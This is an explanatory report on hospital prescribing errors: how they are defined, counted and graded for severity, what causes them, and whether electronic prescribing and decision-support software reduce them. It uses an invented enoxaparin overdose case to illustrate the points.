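# Prescribing errors in hospitals and whether decision-support software reduces them

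## The path from a prescription to a patient, and the terms used

A prescribing error is a mistake in choosing a drug for a patient or in writing the instruction, or order, to give it. In a hospital, doctors write most orders, pharmacists supply the drugs and nurses give them, so several people handle a mistaken order before it can harm the patient. Since the 1990s, hospitals have also tried to prevent these errors with systems in which doctors enter orders on a screen, and with programs that check the orders and warn about dangerous ones.

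*Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) estimates that about 237 million medication errors of all kinds occur in England each year, inside and outside hospitals. About 72% have little or no potential for harm, and nobody knows how many errors staff catch before the drug reaches the patient. *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 100 studies for the World Health Organization and found that about one patient in 20 suffers preventable harm from medicines. About half of that harm (53%) arose when the drug was prescribed.

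Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 78, weighs 80 kg and comes into hospital with a blood clot in her leg. Her kidneys are failing. Her creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is 22 millilitres a minute, compared with around 100 in a healthy young adult. The doctor decides on enoxaparin, an injection that slows clotting. The kidneys remove enoxaparin from the body, so it will build up in Mrs Hall, and too much of it causes bleeding. *Heparin Anticoagulant Therapy and Its Monitoring* gives the usual treatment dose as 1 mg per kilogram, twice a day if the clearance is 30 or more and once a day if it is lower. Mrs Hall should therefore get 80 mg once a day. The doctor orders it twice a day, as would be right for most people of her weight, so she is prescribed double the dose she should get.

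That instruction is a medication order, which covers one drug for one hospital patient and specifies the dose, route and frequency. If Mrs Hall also takes a painkiller and a blood pressure tablet, she has three orders.

The doctor may not have known the rule about kidneys, may not have seen the blood result, or may have meant "once" and picked the wrong line on a menu. Even a doctor who checks the blood result may be misled, because laboratory reports overestimate kidney function in some older people, according to *A Clinical Practice‐Based Comparison of Conventional and Individualized Dosing Strategies*.

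### Four stages, and who can stop the error

The classic account of the path from prescription to patient is *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995). The study followed adult patients on 11 wards and intensive care units in two Boston teaching hospitals for six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited the units daily, asked staff about incidents and read every patient's record. When they found an error that had injured someone, or could have, a colleague from the same profession interviewed each person involved. The team then assigned each error to one of four stages.

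At the ordering stage, the doctor writes the order for Mrs Hall. At transcription and verification, staff copy the order onto the record the nurses work from, and check the copy. Not every hospital has this stage. Nurses worked directly from the doctor's chart in the two Sydney hospitals studied in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues, 2012). At dispensing, the pharmacy prepares the syringes and sends them up. At administration, a nurse injects the drug.

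If Mrs Hall receives the overdose, it counts as an error in ordering, in dispensing and in administration under the Boston team's method, because the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each had a chance to prevent it. The team therefore counted 334 errors behind 264 events.

| Stage of the error | Errors | Patient injured | Not caught, but no injury | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 41 | 26 | 63 |
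| Transcription and verification | 40 | 2 | 25 | 13 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 4 | 21 | 13 |
| Administration | 126 | 40 | 84 | 2 |

Interception means that a pharmacist, nurse or doctor catches an error before the drug reaches the patient. In Boston, nurses made 86% of all interceptions and pharmacists made 12%. Staff caught nearly half of the doctors' ordering errors but almost none of the errors that nurses made while giving a drug, since no one else checks the drug at that stage.

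Staff caught 35 of the 50 wrong-dose errors, a higher share than for ordering errors overall. Mrs Hall's error is probably less likely to be caught. One doctor in the Boston study ordered a gram of the sedative lorazepam instead of a milligram, which a nurse can see at a glance is wrong. Mrs Hall's order for 80 milligrams of enoxaparin twice a day looks ordinary, so the pharmacist or nurse has to know her clearance and the dosing rule to stop it.

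The Boston figures may overstate the share of errors that staff catch, because staff can report an error they have just stopped, whereas an error that nobody noticed had to turn up in the record. A later study at a children's hospital in Sydney suggests that staff catch fewer. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) had independent pharmacists review 35,260 orders. For more than 80% of errors such as a wrong drug, dose or route, the pharmacists found no sign that staff had noticed. That figure may overstate the share of errors that went unnoticed, because a nurse who rings the doctor and gets an order changed may leave no note of the call. It also covers many minor errors, which the Boston team left out.

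Some accounts add a fifth stage, monitoring, in which staff watch how the drug affects the patient and adjust the treatment. The US Institute of Medicine's *Medication Errors* (2006) lists it, and Panagioti and colleagues traced 36% of preventable harm to monitoring and reporting. Monitoring would matter if Mrs Hall had arrived with healthy kidneys that failed on her fourth day in hospital. The order would have been right when the doctor wrote it but dangerous by the end of the week, though nobody had changed it.

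### What counts as an error, and what counts as harm

Many researchers use a definition of prescribing error that Dean and colleagues developed by polling experts. In the version given in *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, a study of trainee doctors, an error occurs when a prescribing decision, or the writing of the prescription, unintentionally and significantly makes treatment less likely to be timely and effective, or raises the risk of harm, "when compared with generally accepted practice".

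The standard is accepted practice, so Mrs Hall's order is an error from the moment the doctor signs it, whatever happens to her afterwards. It would not be an error if the doctor had known about her kidneys, judged the clot the greater danger and deliberately chosen the higher dose. A computer comparing the dose with the clearance could not tell these two cases apart. The definition also excludes habits that only inconvenience the pharmacy, such as ordering a drug the hospital does not stock.

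Mrs Hall's order is a clinical error because it has the wrong frequency. Clinical errors also include a wrong drug, dose or route, and a second order for a drug the patient is already getting. A procedural error is a fault in how the order is written. If the doctor had written "80 mg once a day" but left out the route, or had written the order illegibly, the treatment plan would have been sound but the order would have contained a procedural error.

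At the Sydney hospitals, in the period when every ward used paper charts, Westbrook and colleagues counted 11,168 prescribing errors in 1,923 admissions, nearly six per patient. Of these errors, 74% were procedural. Reviewers graded each error by the harm it did or could have done, and called it serious if it was likely to lead at least to a longer stay, surgery or some permanent loss of function. Clinical errors were only a quarter of the total, but they accounted for 416 of the 522 serious errors, or four fifths. A hospital can therefore greatly reduce its total by preventing procedural errors and still have most of its serious ones.

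An adverse drug event is an injury from the use of a drug, whether or not anyone made a mistake. It is preventable if an error caused it. If Mrs Hall gets the double dose for three days and bleeds into her stomach, she has had a preventable adverse drug event. If the nurse checks her blood results and rings the doctor before the first injection, the overdose is a potential adverse drug event, meaning an error that could have injured her but did not. The same term applies if she gets all six injections and by luck is not harmed. Enoxaparin can cause bleeding in any patient, even at the correct dose, and if that happened to her, it would be an adverse drug event without error. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000) makes the same distinction with an antibiotic. A reaction in a patient with no history of allergy is an adverse drug event without error, but if the allergy was in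 the notes and nobody looked, there was an error.

Medication errors and injuries from drugs overlap little. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) reports 530 medication errors in 10,070 orders on three medical units of a Boston hospital over 51 days. More than half of the errors involved a missed dose, and five (0.9%) injured a patient. The units had 25 adverse drug events (injuries from drugs) in that time, and 20 of them involved no error.

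The ratio at the Sydney children's hospital was similar. When the wards still prescribed on paper, about 10 in every 1,000 clinical errors led to harm that a panel of clinicians could find in the notes. Westbrook and colleagues think this figure is too low, because staff who have not noticed an error seldom order the tests that would reveal its effects. Even if the true rate were several times higher, most errors would still cause no harm.

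Estimates of the share of drug injuries caused by errors vary widely. In the larger Boston study, Leape and colleagues attributed 70 of 247 injuries (28%) to errors. *Automatic Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Geriatric Care* gives a range of 20 to 50%, and the studies reviewed in *Variation of adverse drug events in different settings in Africa* range from 4% to 98%, with a median of 45%. A spread that wide must partly reflect how reviewers decide which injuries were preventable. On the Boston figure, a hospital that eliminated medication errors would still have nearly three quarters of its drug injuries.

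### Software that warns and software that recommends

An electronic prescribing system is software in which clinicians enter medication orders. It is also called computerised physician order entry (CPOE) or electronic medication management. In one of the Sydney hospitals, the doctor picked a drug and got a menu of order sentences with the details already filled in, which the doctor could accept or edit. In the other, the doctor could build the order from drop-down lists, choose a prewritten one, or select a protocol containing several orders. Orders entered this way are legible, but electronic entry alone does not stop a doctor from ordering 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day for Mrs Hall.

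Decision support is software that uses drug knowledge and patient data to warn about an order or to recommend one. *On the alert* (Coleman, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a database of drug facts joined to rules that run while the doctor prescribes. Some decision support is passive, such as a drug reference the doctor can open. An alert is a warning about an order, and it may or may not interrupt the doctor. An override is a doctor's decision to continue with the order despite the alert. Alerts can also go to someone other than the prescriber. At the Dutch hospital in *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, pharmacists review the alerts the system has kept for them and advise the doctor, so the software aids interception.

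Software that warns checks an order the doctor has already written. For Mrs Hall, it would show a message that the dose is too high for her kidneys, and the doctor would have to reconsider and change it. Software that recommends proposes an order before the doctor writes one. With a tool of the kind in *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, the doctor starts with the reason for treatment, here a clot in the leg, and the software proposes an order to fit the patient, 80 mg once a day. If the doctor accepts it, the excessive dose is never ordered. However, a bad recommendation becomes the order if the doctor accepts it without thinking, whereas a doctor can dismiss a bad warning and be no worse off.

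### From a message on the screen to a patient unharmed

The software prevents injury only if each of several steps succeeds. First, it must be able to recognise the error. For Mrs Hall, it needs a rule about enoxaparin and kidney function and access to her latest blood result. When Westbrook and colleagues studied the first Sydney hospital's system, its alerts used neither. They warned about allergies and the most severe drug interactions. The system also had a screen that showed anticoagulant doses beside laboratory results, but a doctor had to open it. The other hospital's system checked some doses against a range, but it would have accepted 80 mg twice a day unless the range accounted for kidney function.

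The clinician must then act on the message. In most systems, clinicians override a large proportion of alerts, according to Coleman and colleagues. The alert about Mrs Hall's kidneys may be the tenth the doctor has seen that morning. The doctor can also ignore a recommended dose and type another.

Suppose the doctor does change the order. Mrs Hall is better off only if nobody else would have caught the error. If the ward pharmacist would have queried the dose an hour later, the alert has usefully saved a phone call but has not prevented an injury.

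Preventing an error prevents an injury only if the error would have harmed the patient. A patient given a double dose for three days might still go home well, as most patients do after most errors. A hospital can therefore halve its count of prescribing errors and see almost no change in injuries, if the errors it eliminated were missing routes, unreadable handwriting, or overdoses that a nurse would have stopped at the bedside.

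## How common prescribing errors are, and how they are counted

Prescribing errors are counted only if someone notices and records them, so the measured rate depends on who was looking, how hard they looked and how they defined an error. Three large British studies found rates between 7% and 11% of medication orders. But EEPRU, the research unit behind the English national estimate, collected 36 studies of medication errors of all kinds, with rates from 0.2% to 90.6%. Hospitals can hardly differ that much, so much of the variation must come from how the studies counted errors.

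### Four ways of counting

The easiest way to count prescribing errors is to add up incident reports, which staff file when they notice an error and think it worth reporting. These reports can cover a whole country, but they miss most errors. *Optimization and impact of an evidence-based pre-audit prescription decision system* reports that China's national monitoring network collected 27,460 medication errors in 2023, of which doctors had caused 19,655. In the English EQUIP study, pharmacists checked orders in just 20 hospitals and found 11,077 prescribing errors in seven days, more than half the Chinese doctors' total for the year (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009, *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees*).

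Reports also rise when staff become more willing to file them. In 2021, reports of prescription errors rose at 98 English hospital trusts (NHS organisations that each run one or more hospitals or other services) and fell at 105, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Almost 6,000 people harmed by prescription errors in NHS last year*. At the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital they rose from 60 to 193 in a year. The error rate there is unlikely to have tripled, since the hospital probably treated more patients than in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and its staff may have reported a larger share of the errors they saw.

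Researchers can calculate an error rate from pharmacists' checks. British ward pharmacists read new orders every weekday as part of their job, so researchers can ask them to record how many orders they read and every error they find. But pharmacists have to recognise the errors during a normal working day, and if the pharmacist on Mrs Hall's ward misses her overdose, researchers won't count it. Pharmacists also tire of filling in forms. Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, the journal version of EQUIP, explain that this is why the team collected data on only one day a month.

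In a chart review, researchers read the records afterwards, with more time and usually a checklist. They find errors that busy staff missed, as the independent reviewers did at the Sydney children's hospital. But they can only judge what someone wrote down, so if Mrs Hall's doctor chose the higher dose on purpose and did not record why, a reviewer will probably count it as an error.

Some teams combine methods, as the Boston team did with staff reports, daily ward visits and a review of every record. This comes closest to a full count, but it takes so much labour that such studies cover only a few wards for a few months. They still miss errors that nobody noticed and that left no trace.

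### What to count, and out of how many

The measured error rate depends heavily on the definition, as Salema, Bell and colleagues (2022) show in *The frequency and nature of prescribing problems by GPs-in-training (REVISiT)*. A pharmacist reviewed 1,028 prescriptions by ten trainee family doctors and classed 92 (8.9%) as errors, using nearly the same definition as the British hospital studies. She classed another 360 as suboptimal, or less than ideal but not wrong enough to be an error. Counting both would have given a rate of 44%. An earlier study of English general practice used the same two categories but found only 7% of prescriptions suboptimal, compared with her 35%. Salema and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly because she was looking especially hard for examples to teach from.

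A strict rule about missing details can push the error rate to 100%. Rasouli-Rad, Ahmadinia and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and types of medication errors in pro re nata medication orders*, studied "as needed" orders, such as a painkiller that the nurse gives when the patient asks, for 400 patients at an Iranian teaching hospital that still prescribes on paper. Two pharmacists checked each order against a list. The reason for the drug was missing from 74.1% of orders and the minimum interval between doses from 91.1%. No order stated how long the drug should continue, so every order counted as faulty. The team did not look for unsuitable drugs, contraindications or interactions, because that would have meant reviewing each patient's full notes. The count therefore consists almost entirely of what this report calls procedural errors.

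The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per order, per admission or per patient-day. Suppose a patient has ten orders, one of them wrong, and stays five days. The error rate is 10% of orders, one per admission, or 200 per 1,000 patient-days. If she stays ten days with no further errors, the rate per patient-day halves, although her doctor prescribed no better. A hospital that gives each patient more drugs will have more errors per admission, even if its error rate per order is the same.

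A 2009 review by Lewis and colleagues, which formed the first part of EQUIP, pooled 65 studies of handwritten hospital prescriptions published since 1985. The median error rate was 7% of orders, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the studies) of 2% to 14%. The median was 52 errors per 100 admissions (interquartile range 8 to 227) and 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days (6 to 212).

The medians of 52 errors per 100 admissions and 24 per 1,000 patient-days are consistent only if the average patient stays about 22 days, which is implausible for most hospitals. The two medians probably come from different sets of studies. Dornan and colleagues also describe the rate of 52 per 100 as errors "affecting" half of admissions, and the Royal College of Physicians repeats this. That is a misreading, because one patient can have several errors. If some patients had three or four, the share of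 admissions with any error could be well under half.

Lewis and colleagues attributed the wide range in error rates partly to differences in definition, method and setting. The median rate was 18% of orders in the ten studies of adults and 4% in the six studies of children. This gap is unlikely to mean that prescribing is safer for children, since their doses need more calculation. Most studies (84%) covered a single hospital, so their rates also depended on the habits of one group of pharmacists or reviewers.

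Three British studies used the same definition of an error, and in each one pharmacists recorded errors during their routine work. The error rates were 8.9% in EQUIP, 7.5% in the Scottish PROTECT study and 10.9% in a study of nine hospitals in north-west England. This range is much narrower than the one Lewis and colleagues found, which supports the view that differences in method contribute to the variation between studies.

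For a hospital where doctors write 5,000 orders a day, the range in the Lewis review works out as follows.

| Error rate | Errors per day | Errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 36,500 |
| 7% | 350 | 127,750 |
| 14% | 700 | 255,500 |

The hospital with 700 errors a day is not necessarily seven times as dangerous as the one with 100. If 74% of the 700 errors are procedural, as they were on paper charts in Sydney, a team that counted only clinical errors would find 182 a day and report a rate of 3.6%. On the Sydney figures, those 182 would still include four fifths of the serious errors.

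### EQUIP

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, commissioned the EQUIP study to find out how far medical education was to blame for prescribing errors by new doctors. According to the original report, the study covered 19 trusts on 20 hospital sites, all in north-west England. This is why the GMC's *Causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* gives the number of hospitals as 19 and the Royal College of Physicians gives it as 20.

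On seven weekdays, about a month apart, the ward pharmacists read every new or rewritten order, including those written overnight, and filled in a form for each error. Two of the days fell after new doctors had started work. Two panels, each with two clinicians and two pharmacists, reviewed the forms in 17 meetings, confirmed that each case was a real error, and agreed on its type and severity.

The pharmacists checked 124,260 orders and found 11,077 errors, a rate of 8.9%. The rates by grade below come from the original report. The last column gives the share of each group's errors that the panels rated in the top two of four severity levels.

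| Who wrote the order | Orders | Errors | Error rate | Serious or potentially lethal, as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctors | 50,016 | 4,190 | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Second-year doctors | 34,781 | 3,568 | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Doctors in fixed-term specialty training posts | 16,834 | 1,391 | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| Career doctors below consultant | 4,395 | 300 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Consultants | 3,177 | 188 | 5.9% | 10.1% |
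| Nurses | 977 | 60 | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Pharmacists | 179 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Not known | 13,901 | 1,380 | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| All | 124,260 | 11,077 | 8.9% | 7.2% |

Second-year doctors had the highest error rate, in large part because they wrote more of their orders at admission, when errors were most common. Errors occurred in 13.4% of orders written at admission, 7.6% of new orders during the stay, 6.4% of orders at discharge and 3.9% of orders copied from a full chart onto a fresh one. Second-year doctors wrote 41% of their orders at admission, compared with 29% for first-year doctors. For new orders during the stay, the two groups had almost the same error rate, 8.6% and 8.5%.

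Consultants made fewer errors, but they made serious or potentially lethal ones at about the same rate as first-year doctors, roughly six per 1,000 orders. The consultants' figure is based on only 19 errors, so it could easily be too high or too low. The table also shows who wrote each order, which is often not the person who decided what to prescribe. Consultants tell juniors what to prescribe on ward rounds, and Ashcroft and colleagues accept that the study may understate how much senior doctors contribute to errors.

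The often-quoted finding that first- and second-year doctors are more than twice as likely as consultants to make an error comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the stage of the stay and whether the order was electronic. Before adjustment, the report gives first-year doctors 1.90 times the consultants' odds of an error, but the counts in its own table give about 1.5. The counts in the journal version, where the consultants' rate is 4.8%, do match the 1.90. The team presumably corrected the data after producing the table and before running the model. If so, 4.8% is the better figure and the gap between juniors and consultants is wider than the table suggests. The journal version also counts 11,235 errors in 10,986 orders, since one order can contain two errors, so 8.8% of all orders contained an error.

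The most common error, at 29.8%, was failing to order a drug the patient should have had on arrival, usually one they already took at home. An alert that checks orders as the doctor enters them can do little about these omissions. Doses that were too low made up 11.1% of errors, and doses that were too high, like Mrs Hall's, made up 8.5%. Interactions and allergies, which the alerts in the first Sydney hospital covered, together made up about 1%.

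Dornan and colleagues report that pharmacists caught almost all the errors before they could affect patients, but they give no number. The forms had a section for actual harm, but pharmacists filled it in too rarely for the team to analyse it. The claim also follows largely from the method, because the study counted only errors that pharmacists had found and could therefore correct. The errors they overlooked, which were the most likely to reach a patient, were never recorded. EQUIP is good evidence of how often pharmacists find errors, but it cannot show what proportion of all errors they catch.

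### How severity is graded, and why graders disagree

Few errors do visible harm, so researchers usually grade them by the harm they could have done. EQUIP's panels used four levels: minor, significant, serious and potentially lethal. Leaving the route off an order is minor, as is ordering the cholesterol drug simvastatin for the morning instead of the night. Leaving out a patient's regular medicine is significant. For drugs with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a harmful one, an overdose of up to four times the normal dose is significant, four to ten times is serious, and more than ten times is potentially lethal.

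The panels in EQUIP graded 40% of errors minor, 53% significant, about 5% serious and just under 2% potentially lethal. About one order in 155 therefore had a serious or potentially lethal error. Many errors were graded significant because of the rule about regular medicines. The pharmacists recorded 3,950 omissions at admission or discharge, which could account for up to two thirds of the 5,850 significant errors.

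Mrs Hall's order shows how careful graders can disagree. She would get twice the dose she should, so the error is significant by the size of the overdose. But the scale also calls an error serious if the drug would reach toxic levels in the blood or if the order could make the patient's condition worse, and both are possible because her kidneys are failing. A grader who thinks of a major bleed might choose potentially lethal, because that level includes a high potential for a life-threatening reaction given the patient's history. These graders have all read the scale correctly, but they differ about how likely the bleed is and whether to grade the likely outcome or the worst one. EQUIP's panels talked until they agreed on a single grade, which hides how far apart the members started.

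Severity is hard to compare across studies because they grade it on different scales. Lewis and colleagues did not compare it for this reason, although 74% of the studies they reviewed had graded it. The Sydney reviewers graded errors by the harm to the patient, not by the size of the overdose, and rated about 5% as serious. In EQUIP, 7% of errors fell into the top two severity levels, but the two percentages can't show which hospitals' errors were more dangerous.

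### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent publications have not narrowed the range much. *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers*, the 2026 plan for a new review, still cites medians of 7% to 32% of orders, taken from earlier reviews of paper prescribing. Kwiecień-Jaguś, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and Kopeć (2025), in *Understanding Medication Errors in Intensive Care Settings and Operating Rooms*, found medication error rates of 1.32% to 31.7% in intensive care and 7.3% to 12% in operating theatres across 13 studies. Most of those studies concerned errors in giving the drug, so the rates are of little use for estimating how common prescribing errors are.

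Good figures are harder to find for hospitals with electronic systems. Three of EQUIP's 20 hospitals prescribed electronically for at least part of the patient's stay, and the odds of an error were 12% lower for electronic orders. *Evaluating medication discrepancies and harm* (2025) compares two ways of working in a statewide electronic system, but it counts discrepancies, which usually means mismatches between the medicines a patient takes at home and those ordered in hospital. That count can't be converted into errors per order. Error rates from electronic and paper hospitals are also not quite comparable, even with the same definition. An electronic system that rejects orders without a dose or a route removes those errors from the count, so wrong drugs and wrong doses make up a higher proportion of the errors that remain.

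### Where the 237 million comes from

Nobody counted the 237 million medication errors that England is supposed to have each year. Elliott, Camacho and Faria (2020), in *Economic analysis of the prevalence and clinical and economic burden*, the journal version of the 2018 estimate, took error rates from UK studies and multiplied them by the number of chances to make each kind of error in a year. The results, in millions, were:

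| Stage | General practice and community pharmacy | Care homes | Hospitals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 43.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 50.7 |
| Discharge from hospital | – | – | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Dispensing | 32.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 37.8 |
| Giving the drug | – | 91.8 | 37.1 | 129.0 |
| Monitoring | 14.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 16.5 |
| All stages | 91.0 | 99.0 | 47.3 | 237.3 |

Hospital prescribing accounts for 4.04 million errors, or 1.7% of the total, and for 3.6% of the errors that could cause moderate or severe harm. The largest single category is care home staff giving drugs wrongly.

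Elliott and colleagues got the 4.04 million by multiplying 9.36 million hospital admissions by 4.78 orders each and by EQUIP's error rate. The 4.78 is the number of new orders per patient that EQUIP's pharmacists checked, and they saw most patients on only one day. Patients probably get more orders than that over a whole stay, so the estimate may be low. But EQUIP's rate already includes discharge prescriptions, and the model adds discharge errors again as a separate line, using a rate from mental health hospitals.

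Other assumptions affect the total more. The model assumes staff give each drug once a day. When Elliott and colleagues tried twice-daily doses and alternative error rates, the total ranged from 238 million to 590 million. The number of errors that could cause moderate or severe harm was less sensitive to these changes, ranging from 67 million to 93 million.

Elliott and colleagues estimated deaths separately from the 237 million errors. They had no data linking errors to patient harm, so they started from studies of drug injuries and assumed that the "definitely avoidable" injuries were the ones caused by errors.

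To estimate deaths from errors outside hospital, Elliott and colleagues used a study of 18,820 admissions to two English hospitals. Drug injuries had caused 5.2% of the admissions, 2.3% of those patients died, and 9% of the injuries were definitely avoidable. Elliott and colleagues assumed that 9% of the deaths were avoidable too. Applying these percentages to 5.82 million emergency admissions a year gives 627 avoidable deaths a year.

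The estimate of deaths from errors inside hospital is based on a study of 3,695 hospital stays, in which drug injuries contributed to 14 deaths and directly caused one of them. In that study, 6.4% of the drug injuries were definitely avoidable. Applying that percentage to the 14 deaths gives 0.9 of an avoidable death, and scaling that up to all overnight admissions in England gives the national estimate of 1,081 deaths.

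The "1700+ lives" in BMJ Group's 2020 press notice, *Avoidable consequences cost NHS upwards of £98 million and 1700+ lives*, is the sum of 627 deaths linked to errors outside hospital and 1,081 linked to errors in hospital. Many of the 1,081 patients were probably very ill already, and the drug injury was only one contributing factor. Counting only the hospital deaths that the injury directly caused reduces the hospital figure to 85 and the total to 712. Including injuries that were only possibly avoidable in both figures raises the total to about 14,000, and the costliest scenario reaches 22,303. The hospital figure would include deaths from prescribing errors along with deaths from errors in dispensing, giving and monitoring drugs, and the model cannot separate them.

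## How many errors come from limited knowledge

Mrs Hall's order would look the same whether her doctor did not know the dosing rule, missed the blood result or picked the wrong line on a menu, so a pharmacist counting errors can't tell which happened. Researchers have to ask the doctor or infer the cause from the order. Their estimates of the share of prescribing errors caused by limited knowledge range from about a quarter to about 60%, depending on the method.

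### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Most researchers sort errors with a scheme from *Human Error* (1990), a book by the psychologist James Reason. The scheme separates slips and lapses, in which a doctor has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, from mistakes, in which the plan is wrong.

A slip is a failure of attention. Patient Care's *Prescribing errors* describes a doctor who chose one of two suitable drugs but, distracted by interruptions, wrote the dose of the other. A lapse is a failure of memory. Another doctor in the article switched a patient to the slow-release version of a drug but forgot to delete the ordinary version from the chart.

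A rule-based mistake happens when a doctor applies a familiar rule where it does not fit, or fails to apply the right one. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* (Alanazi, Tully and Lewis, 2019) gives an example close to Mrs Hall's case: a doctor orders the usual dose of enoxaparin without taking the patient's kidneys into account. A knowledge-based mistake happens when the doctor lacks the knowledge to make a good plan. The paper's example is a doctor who starts the heart drug digoxin without a loading dose (a larger first dose), not knowing that the patient needs one.

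A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. For example, one junior doctor sometimes left the length of an antibiotic course off the order when there was nobody to ask and no reference book available, because "I know pharmacy will ring back".

It is often hard to tell whether a doctor's mistake was rule-based or knowledge-based. Alanazi and colleagues call the enoxaparin overdose rule-based because the doctor did what is right for most patients. Nichols, Copeland and colleagues (2008) interviewed staff at an Australian hospital for *Learning from error* and classed failures to adjust a dose for kidney failure as knowledge-based. They accept that some of the mistakes they classed as knowledge-based could have been classed as rule-based.

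*Why do interns make prescribing errors?* (Coombes, Stowasser and colleagues, 2008) describes an intern (a doctor in the first year after graduation) in Brisbane who made nearly the same error as Mrs Hall's doctor. The intern said that a senior had told them what to prescribe. They had not known that enoxaparin was a problem in kidney failure, and doubted they could work out the patient's kidney function from her blood result anyway.

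This intern was missing one fact about the drug and one about the patient. Teaching material from the University of Leeds classes both as knowledge-based mistakes, but they have different remedies. A doctor who does not know the dosing rule needs training, a reference book or a colleague's advice, while one who knows the rule but has not seen that Mrs Hall's clearance is 22 needs the result on the screen when writing the order.

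### What expert panels concluded

The Boston study described earlier is still the most detailed attempt to trace drug errors to their causes. The team published its count of injuries separately, in *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen and colleagues, 1995). It found 247 injuries and 194 potential adverse drug events in 4,031 admissions. Of the serious and life-threatening injuries, 42% were preventable, compared with 18% of the less severe injuries. None of the few deaths was preventable.

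Leape and colleagues then looked for the causes of the 334 errors. After the interviews, a panel of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and a systems analyst met to discuss each case. Some errors had more than one plausible cause, but the panel recorded only the one it judged most important. For the 130 ordering errors, the causes were:

| Main cause | Ordering errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor did not know enough about the drug | 47 | 36% |
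| Doctor lacked information about the patient | 31 | 24% |
| Doctor broke an established procedure | 25 | 19% |
| Slip or memory lapse | 14 | 11% |
| Inadequate monitoring | 11 | 8% |
| Other or unclassified | 2 | 2% |

Lack of drug knowledge and lack of patient information together account for 60% of ordering errors. The drug-knowledge errors included overdoses in patients with kidney failure and large doses of the sedative haloperidol in elderly people. In a typical patient-information error, a doctor ordered potassium without knowing that the patient's kidneys had failed. Mrs Hall's overdose could belong in either group, depending on what her doctor knew.

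In 15 of the 31 cases described as "lacked information", the doctor ordered a drug to which the patient had a known allergy, even though the allergy was in the hospital chart. At one of the hospitals, as many as six people could record an allergy in different parts of the notes, and doctors had no single place where they could reliably find it. The panel also found cases in which someone had written the allergy at the top of the order sheet and a doctor had ordered the drug directly below.

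Nurses caught 55 of the 63 ordering errors that staff stopped in time, and pharmacists caught the other eight.

The share of errors that Leape and colleagues attributed to drug knowledge depends on what they counted. Lack of drug knowledge was the main cause of 36% of errors at the ordering stage but 22% across all stages, because nurses and pharmacists less often erred for this reason. The panel also looked for the organisational weakness behind each error, and traced 29% of errors to the way drug knowledge reached hospital staff. Lack of drug knowledge played a part in about a third of events (91 of 264). All four figures are correct, so people citing the study can choose whichever best supports their argument.

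Lesar, Briceland and Stein (1997), in *Factors related to errors in medication prescribing*, reached nearly the same total by a different method. Over a year, pharmacists at a 631-bed teaching hospital caught 2,103 prescribing errors they thought clinically important, about four per 1,000 orders. The researchers sampled every third error, which left 696 that could have harmed a patient. A physician and two pharmacists then reviewed each one and named a factor likely to be related to it.

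"Factors Related to Errors in Medication Prescribing" (1997) linked 30% of errors to knowledge of drug treatment and 29% to knowledge of patient factors that affect treatment. Calculations, decimal points and units accounted for 17.5%, and wrong drug names, forms or abbreviations for 13.4%. The most common specific factor, at 13.9%, was a decline in kidney or liver function that called for a different drug or dose. Allergy to the prescribed class of drug came second, at 12.1%.

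The two knowledge groups also include failures to use knowledge, however. One covers knowledge "and the application of knowledge" about drugs, and the other covers knowledge "and use of knowledge" about patients. A doctor who knew the enoxaparin rule but forgot it when prescribing would therefore be counted. The 59% is the share of errors that a fully informed and attentive doctor would have avoided, which is larger than the share made by doctors who lacked the knowledge.

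### What doctors said about their own errors

Researchers who interviewed prescribers and classified their errors by Reason's scheme mostly found more slips than gaps in knowledge. *Causes of prescribing errors in hospital inpatients* (Dean, Schachter and colleagues, 2002) describes one such study at a British teaching hospital, where pharmacists identified 88 potentially serious errors in two months of 1999. The researchers interviewed the 41 prescribers responsible for 44 of them. Most of the errors came from slips in attention or failure to apply a relevant rule.

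Lack of knowledge could explain more errors than that finding suggests, because a doctor may fail to apply a rule by never having learned it. Patient Care reports that one mistake in the study was made by a prescriber who did not know that the dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin has to be reduced in kidney failure. The doctors listed lack of knowledge among the risk factors, along with workload, poor communication and prescribing for other teams' patients. The researchers' first recommendation was that hospitals should train junior doctors in the principles of dosing before they start to prescribe, which suggests that they thought knowledge mattered.

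In Brisbane, Coombes and colleagues interviewed 14 interns about 21 errors, usually for about 45 minutes and always within three days of the error. They recorded at least two kinds of contributing factor for every error, with a median of four, so no factor could have been the only cause. People cite the finding that lack of drug knowledge was never the only cause as evidence against the idea that ignorance explains prescribing errors, but the same was true of every other factor, including tiredness.

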